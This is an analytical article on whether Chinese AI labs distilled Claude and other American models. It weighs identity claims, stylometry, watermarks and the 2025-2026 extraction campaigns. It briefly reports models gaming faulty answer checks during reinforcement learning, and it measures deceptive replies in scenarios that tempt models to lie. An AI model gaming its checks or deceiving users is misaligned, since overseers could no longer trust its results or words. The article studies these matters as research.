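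A model's claim to be another model does not prove that it was distilled from that model. Users reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself DeepSeek when they asked in Chinese what model it was. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, found that it called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. Thirty-six of the 102 models named a different model at least once. If these answers proved distillation, Anthropic would have distilled both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A likelier explanation is that Chinese web text often pairs questions about a model's identity with those names.

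The confusion doesn't seem to be Sonnet 4.6's usual behaviour. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which tracks how often models identify themselves correctly in ten languages, it did so at least 84% of the time in every language, including Chinese. The rate for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 ranges from 67% in Chinese to 100% in German, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 66% in English to 100% in Korean. A model with a low rate may have given no name rather than a rival's. Because rates can vary this much between languages, a test in one language can't establish how a model usually answers.

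### Kimi K3 and the requests passed to Claude

In July 2026, users reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was calling itself Claude, while Anthropic was accusing Moonshot of distilling its models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* confirms the reports. On July 17, the researchers asked Kimi K3 directly about its identity ten times, with no system prompt. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. With so few replies, the true rate of Claude answers could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

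By July 20 the behaviour had gone. Kimi K3 gave its own name in all ten replies to the same question, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 replies across four versions of the test. If the rate had still been 40%, the chance of no such claims in ten replies would have been 0.6%. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. A new system prompt could have stopped the behaviour overnight without changing what the model had learned.

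The same post describes a separate, better-controlled study by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He collected 48 replies each from a Qwen model and a GPT model, and neither model claimed to be Claude in any of them. Most of Kimi K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question. When he wrote the beginning of a reply and let Kimi K3 continue it, the model produced exact version codes such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models don't give these codes when they describe themselves, so Kimi K3 can't have learned them from Claude's descriptions of itself. The codes appear in records of API requests, which a company would have if it had collected answers from Claude, but also in public software that uses Claude.

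Some of the replies may actually have come from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and displayed the responses as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, most of them to Claude's Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. If a customer in such a session asked "Who are you?" and received the answer "Claude", that answer would have been correct.

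Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and its attribution of the accounts to Moonshot rests on its own investigation, though it has direct records of the requests that reached its servers. Anthropic also says that Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed conversations and used them for training, so relaying and distillation may both have occurred.

If the company relayed requests to Claude, an outsider testing its model through the API might be comparing Claude with itself. Kimi K3's style is some evidence against this. In scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies, and Kimi K3 did so in 11%. Kimi K3 used em dashes in 95% of its replies and Sonnet 4.6 in none, so Sonnet 4.6 can't have written most of Kimi K3's replies. But Opus may write differently from Sonnet, and a company could relay only some requests.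 If a model's weights are public, researchers can settle the question by running it on their own computers.

### How much a claim should count

Bayes' rule shows how to weigh a claim when it has several possible causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that before asking any questions an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model learned from Claude's answers. Suppose also that 40% of models distilled from Claude would call themselves Claude in the investigator's test, and that 15% of other models would do so for some other reason. If the model says it is Claude, the probability that it is a student becomes

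$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.120}{0.225} \approx 53\%$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be students, and 120 of those would make the claim. Of the 700 others, 105 would also make it. The claim therefore raises the probability that a model is a student from 30% to about 53%.

The result depends heavily on how often models that are not students make the claim. The probability would rise to 90% if only 2% of them did, but would stay at 30% if 40% did, because the claim would then be equally common among students and non-students. Asking the same model fifty more times measures how often it says "Claude", but doesn't help much in finding its origin, because all fifty replies may share a cause other than distillation.

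Zhong's experiment measured the rates for one base model, OLMo-3-32B. It claimed to be Claude about 19 times as often after training on Sonnet 4's answers as after training on answers by people (52.8% against 2.8%). It claimed to be GPT only about 1.5 times as often after training on GPT-4o's answers (70.5% against 45.5%). If the chance of distillation were 30% beforehand, a single reply of "I'm Claude" from that model would raise it to 89%, while "I'm ChatGPT" would raise it to only 40%. A claim to be a less famous model is better evidence, because fewer models make that claim without having been distilled from it.

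These rates don't apply directly to a commercial model such as Kimi K3, whose developer has trained it to give a particular name. They will also change as more of Claude's writing appears on the web. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* adds that many developers have trained their models not to say "I am ChatGPT", because that mistake has been common for years. A model may therefore say "Claude" partly because its developer worked harder to remove "ChatGPT".

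### Why the right name shows little

With the same invented figures, a model that doesn't claim to be Claude still has a 23% chance of being its student, down from 30% before the test. The drop would be even smaller if developers routinely corrected the names their students gave. If only 16% of students and 15% of other models claimed to be Claude, a model that didn't would still have an almost exactly 30% chance of being a student.

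The developer can easily correct the name by replacing "Claude" with the product's name throughout the data, adding examples that answer questions about the model's identity, and stating the right name in the system prompt. Deleting the teacher's name alone may not be enough, as happened with Zhong's student models, but training the model on the right name usually works. In Lee and colleagues' test, fine-tuning reduced the Qwen2.5 models' false claims from about one attempt in five to almost none.

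Alibaba may have kept the same teacher for the Qwen models that Krishna and Jain tested, even though the name the models gave changed. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, false identity claims fell from 74% to 14% between two versions that both learned from Claude. Anyone judging by those claims would have concluded that Alibaba had largely stopped training on Claude's answers.

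GLM 5.2, from Zhipu, is harder to interpret. It identified itself correctly in all ten runs without a system prompt. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, the share of its replies containing Claude's "with you" phrases rose from 12% to 42%, so it had evidently learned something about how Claude writes. But it also began to say "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.6. This looks more like a caricature of Claude than a stored copy, and a model could learn such a caricature from web text.

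The instruction also cut GLM 5.2's share of deceptive replies from between 63% and 69% to 22% in the scenarios that tempted it to lie. Other identities, including ChatGPT, GLM itself and an unnamed helpful assistant, reduced the share to between 20% and 40%, so most of the drop was not specific to Claude and is not evidence that GLM 5.2 learned Claude's character. Kimi K3 was almost never deceptive, whichever name it had.

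### Testing the writing for a teacher

A model's ordinary answers can be better evidence of its origin than its statements about itself. *Models inherit the writer, not who the writer was imitating* (2026) examines what happens when one teacher writes in the style of another, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as teachers. The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise which of the three had written an answer. It correctly identified the writer of 82.1% of new answers, where guessing would be right a third of the time. A simpler classifier, which used only features such as punctuation, formatting and length, was correct for 76.3%.

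They then had each teacher imitate the other two and trained 36 students on the resulting answers. The students' writing moved towards the imitated model by about 11 percentage points on the classifier's scale, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Claims to be the model that had written the answers remained 17.7 points above the level after training on human answers. A student of Gemini could therefore write more like Claude without becoming more likely to say it was Claude.

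The classifier was wrong about 18% of single answers, but when its scores were averaged over 100 prompts, the true teacher scored highest for 35 of the 36 students, even though every teacher had been imitating another model. This is encouraging for tracing a student to one of three known candidate teachers. It provides little evidence about false alarms, because the classifier had to choose one of the three and would have named a teacher even for a model that had learned from none of them.

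In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) also tried to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, using students trained to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. They found that shared words and phrases were unreliable evidence. Grammatical patterns, such as how often a determiner is followed by two adjectives and a noun, worked better. A student summarising a news story has to use different words from those in its training data, but it can still arrange them as its teacher did.

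Both methods depend on habits that the teacher happens to have. A provider can instead add a pattern of its own, called a watermark. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new token, and the software makes green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text also learns to favour green tokens. To test a suspect, the provider counts the green tokens in its output. A model that has never seen the watermark should choose green about half the time. If $G$ of $N$ tokens are green, the distance from that expectation in standard errors is

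$$z = \frac{G - N/2}{\sqrt{N/4}}$$

Suppose 52% of the suspected model's tokens are green. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, $z$ is about 1.3, and a model not trained on watermarked text would score at least that high about one time in ten. In a sample of 10,000, $z$ is 4, and the chance falls to about one in 30,000. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so the tester must count each repeated phrase only once.

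Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that such traces survive training. When they had access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark with a false alarm probability below one in 100,000, even if only 5% of the student's training text contained it. No identity test has a comparable bound on false alarms. However, the provider must have added the watermark before anyone collected the text, and rewriting the answers before training can weaken it. A negative result is therefore much less conclusive than a positive one.

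Shared rare errors can work in a similar way without any preparation by the provider. Common mistakes are poor evidence, because unrelated models often make the same ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tester finds 20 rare mistakes in the teacher's answers, each of which a student would repeat 10% of the time and an unrelated model 1%. Each mistake that the suspect repeats multiplies the odds of distillation by 10, and each one it avoids multiplies them by 0.91. If it repeats two and avoids eighteen, the odds rise by a factor of 18, and a 30% suspicion becomes 89%. A tester who counted only the two matches would wrongly arrive at 98%. The calculation also fails if both models learned the mistakes from the same web page.

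Another possible test, based on Zhong's experiment, is to fine-tune the suspect model lightly on Claude's answers and see how readily it begins to call itself Claude. Qwen3.5-397B did so in 0.6% of replies before fine-tuning, 4.0% after fine-tuning on answers written by people, and 40.3% after fine-tuning on Claude's. Among finished models, only some Chinese ones showed a strong effect for Claude or Gemini. This is consistent with earlier distillation, but the other developers may also have trained their models more firmly in their own identity. Zhong is unsure whether the result can serve as evidence, and nobody has yet measured how often such a test would give a false positive.

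Even a perfect trace of Claude's writing would show only that Claude's text reached the student's training data. The text could have come from a secret campaign of millions of requests, from a company that resells other people's conversations, or from web pages where users had posted Claude's answers. Telling these apart requires evidence about who sent the requests and what they did with the replies.

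## What the large copying campaigns of 2025 and 2026 show

Anthropic attributes about 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies that were developing their own models. The number shows that these companies wanted a stronger model's answers very much, but it doesn't measure what their models learned from them. American security agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, while several researchers think it matters less than reinforcement learning, computing power and engineering. The public accusations rest mainly on the scale of the campaigns. Measuring the effect would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without.

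### The reported scale

In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges by three companies. An exchange is one request and the response to it. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns, the largest of which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The counts below are minimums:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
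| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | new responses to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
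| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | reasoning, cleaning of training data |

Most of these targets are skills that take many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. A student can learn such skills from examples far more easily than a large store of facts, so the companies chose what distillation does best. They also wanted to copy the newest model available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

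Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't check its attributions. The increase between February and July may reflect better detection as well as larger campaigns.

### Why the number of exchanges doesn't measure transfer

Many exchanges never become training examples. A coding agent sends a new request at almost every step, so if a typical task took 50 steps, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. Companies also used Claude to process data they already had. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had collected earlier, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. Some exchanges were customers' requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relayed to Claude, and the companies may have kept only some of them for training.

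Thousands of grades from Claude can guide a student model's reinforcement learning, even though a single mark, such as 7 out of 10, contains almost none of Claude's reasoning. An exchange with Claude does not equal one unit of copied ability, whether the company used it for grading or as an example to imitate.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, estimated how much training data the February figures represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. By this estimate, the two companies had enough text to improve their models meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would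 have a negligible effect at most on its next model.

At the same rate, Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, much more than fine-tuning normally uses. Alibaba may have discarded most of the text, used some of it earlier in training, or collected much shorter responses than Lambert assumed. The effect on its Qwen models would differ in each case.

More text also brings diminishing returns, as both Muennighoff and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab found, so a student doesn't learn ten times as much from a campaign ten times as large. Lambert says researchers have often seen a teacher's answers unexpectedly make a student worse, so a company still has to find out which answers help and how to combine them with its other data.

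The counts can also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects and has no records of requests to GPT or Gemini. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that volume doesn't determine quality, since DeepSeek had made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax but was still among China's strongest developers. Gaps in the counts weaken this evidence. DeepSeek may have relied on other teachers, and two months later Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to it in two weeks, about 80 times the earlier figure. Sokhansanj's general point still holds, because nobody has shown that the companies with the most exchanges gained the most.

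### The claim that distillation is the core

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China), and described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

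The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that a company considers distillation worthwhile, but a company can send millions of requests that contribute only a modest part of its model's ability, because they are cheap compared with its other work. The agencies also say that distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. They don't estimate that cost or say how much time the companies saved.

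The list of teachers for DeepSeek raises another problem. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models". At least eight of the twelve came out after the first release of R1 in January 2025. The table shows which of the listed models were public by the time each DeepSeek model came out:

| DeepSeek model | Release | Listed teachers already available |
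|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | the same |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | also Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | also the Gemini 2.5 previews and, for six days, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | also Grok 4 and, for about two weeks, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI released no models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

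The agencies' list makes more sense if "R1 and V3" includes later versions. DeepSeek could have trained R1-0528 on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, and V3.1 on outputs from Grok 4. Only for V3.2 could it have used every model on the list. But DeepSeek released no version under the R1 name after May 2025, so Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the V3 series. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give, so either that period is too short or DeepSeek did not use all these models as described.

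These discrepancies mean that most of the listed models can't explain the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, but DeepSeek may still have distilled American models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were on the list and available at the time, weren't trained to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 was, and Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, but o1 isn't on the agencies' list for DeepSeek.

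The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October. They may mean M2.1, from December. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a license that allows others to train on its outputs. Training on them would be authorised distillation by the Frontier Model Forum's definition.

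### Did Claude Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. According to the German broadcaster DW, it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. The advisory later repeated the accusation that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3.

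Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers complained that officials had offered no justification. They also objected to calling distillation theft of intellectual property, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

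Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on June 9, 36 days before the date Xian gives for K3. That is still too short to pretrain and finish a leading model, but Moonshot could have had a nearly finished model in June and added Fable 5's answers to its last stages of training. MiniMax's change of teacher within a day shows how quickly a company can start collecting answers from a new model.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert nevertheless thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. He says a company normally uses a teacher's answers early in post-training, the work that turns a base model into a finished product. It then generates and filters more data and does a lot of reinforcement learning. A teacher that becomes available near the end of this process can therefore contribute little. Lambert also thinks that grading with Fable 5 throughout reinforcement learning would be too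 expensive and wouldn't help much.

Anthropic's September report supports part of the accusation, but not the part about Fable 5. It says Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning extensively, mostly from the older Opus models. Zhipu is the only company it describes as trying to distill Fable, and Zhipu gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The agencies may have evidence that they haven't published. The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is much stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 produced K3's high scores.

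### The replies from China

China's government rejected the September advisory within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also objected that the agencies had provided no evidence.

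The defence that the companies are self-reliant implies that they have little need of American models' answers, whereas the defence that everyone distills concedes that they may use them. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry did not respond to any of the allegations about particular companies. By September 10, no company was publicly known to have rebutted them either. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company may have legal or commercial reasons not to describe its training data. But it leaves the advisory's list of models without a detailed answer, even though the problems with dates gave DeepSeek an obvious first point to dispute.

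The charge of a double standard has some support. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that AI companies generally distill each other, as Sokhansanj reports. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so some of this distillation may have been authorised.

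Chinese documents show that distillation is widespread but leave its effect uncertain. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A paper from February 2026 describes using plans written by GPT-4o to teach a smaller model to coordinate programming agents.

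These open academic projects are much smaller than the alleged campaigns, but they show why distillation is attractive to a company with limited computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a company can pay once for an answer to a difficult question and reuse it in training. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

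Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models, and their accounts included no measurements. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What else could make the students strong

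A student's base model can explain much of its performance. In Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter's experiment, students built on different base models performed very differently after training on the same solutions. A company that pretrains a large, capable model may therefore get excellent results from distilled data that would do little for a competitor with a weaker base model. It is impossible to tell from the finished model alone how much of its ability came from the base model and how much from the distilled data.

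Reinforcement learning is another explanation. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that companies use distilled answers mostly to give a model a basic ability to reason, and that the large improvements come when the model practises on tasks with checkable answers. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra and says the company also distills other models, thinks the difficult problems are building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and preventing the model from exploiting faults in the checks, none of which a teacher's answers solve.

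DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which started without worked examples, supports this view. A company without a teacher model could also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct attempts, though this takes more computing. Or it could pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do. Beren thinks Chinese companies prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier than managing people, not because China lacks experts.

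In the same research, a smaller Qwen model improved much more from training on R1's answers than from direct reinforcement learning, which shows why a teacher can be valuable. Beren's argument is most convincing for companies whose models can already solve some of the problems, as the leading Chinese developers' models can.

Lambert similarly thinks distillation contributed more to a model's final performance before companies expanded reinforcement learning. He expects it to remain most useful when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of examples. He also notes that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest teachers and often get better results from smaller ones. If so, a company that loses access to Claude may find a suitable replacement among open models.

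Computing power and other companies' published methods contribute too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with the most computing power are more likely to make major software discoveries, and lists replicating those discoveries as a way for others to catch up. Reproducing a published training method is not distillation, because it does not require outputs from the inventor's model. Lambert points out that distillation can also substitute for computing power, because each answer comes from a model running on someone else's chips.

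### The comparison that would isolate distillation

To measure the effect of the teacher's answers, researchers would make three copies of one base model. They would fine-tune one on the teacher's answers and another on an open model's answers to the same prompts, and give the third no answers from another model. All three would then receive the same reinforcement learning. The researchers would repeat each run with different random seeds and test the resulting models on skills the answers covered and skills they didn't.

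With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Source of answers | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed teacher | 60 | 78 |
| Open model | 54 | 76 |
| None | 35 | 71 |

Before reinforcement learning, the gap between the top and bottom rows would suggest that the closed teacher adds 25 points. After reinforcement learning, its advantage would be 7 points over no outside answers and only 2 over the open model's answers. Each figure would be correct for its own comparison, but the 2-point difference is the best guide to what the company would lose if it could no longer query the closed teacher. If the company's other work raised its score by one point a month, the loss would delay it by two months.

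Researchers have published parts of this comparison. Guo, Yang and colleagues compared training on R1's answers with reinforcement learning, but the student that learned from R1 received no reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic measured how much full reasoning added over summaries, but both students learned from Claude. In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can greatly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures and no comparison for any accused company's model.

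Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, to study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open models would provide the same help. The study wouldn't need the accused companies' cooperation, because an American developer could distill its own model into a published Chinese base model and vary the source of the answers. But the result would depend on how closely the developer matched the companies' prompts and later training, which outsiders know only in part.

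Changes in access provide some evidence in the meantime. Since October 2026, Anthropic has reported much less extraction of Claude's reasoning. In November, Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who attributed this partly to more effective safeguards against distillation. This is the most direct sign so far that a leading Chinese developer depended on another company's answers.

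It is still one anonymous account of a delay with several causes, and it doesn't show how good GLM-5.5 would have been with more of the teacher's data. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same month. The United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres from November 19, which could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The two restrictions arrived within weeks of each other, so a slowdown in 2027 wouldn't by itself show which one caused it.

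Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to answers from American models would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data. If so, Z.AI and Moonshot should fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance, even though Anthropic attributes by far the largest campaign to Alibaba.
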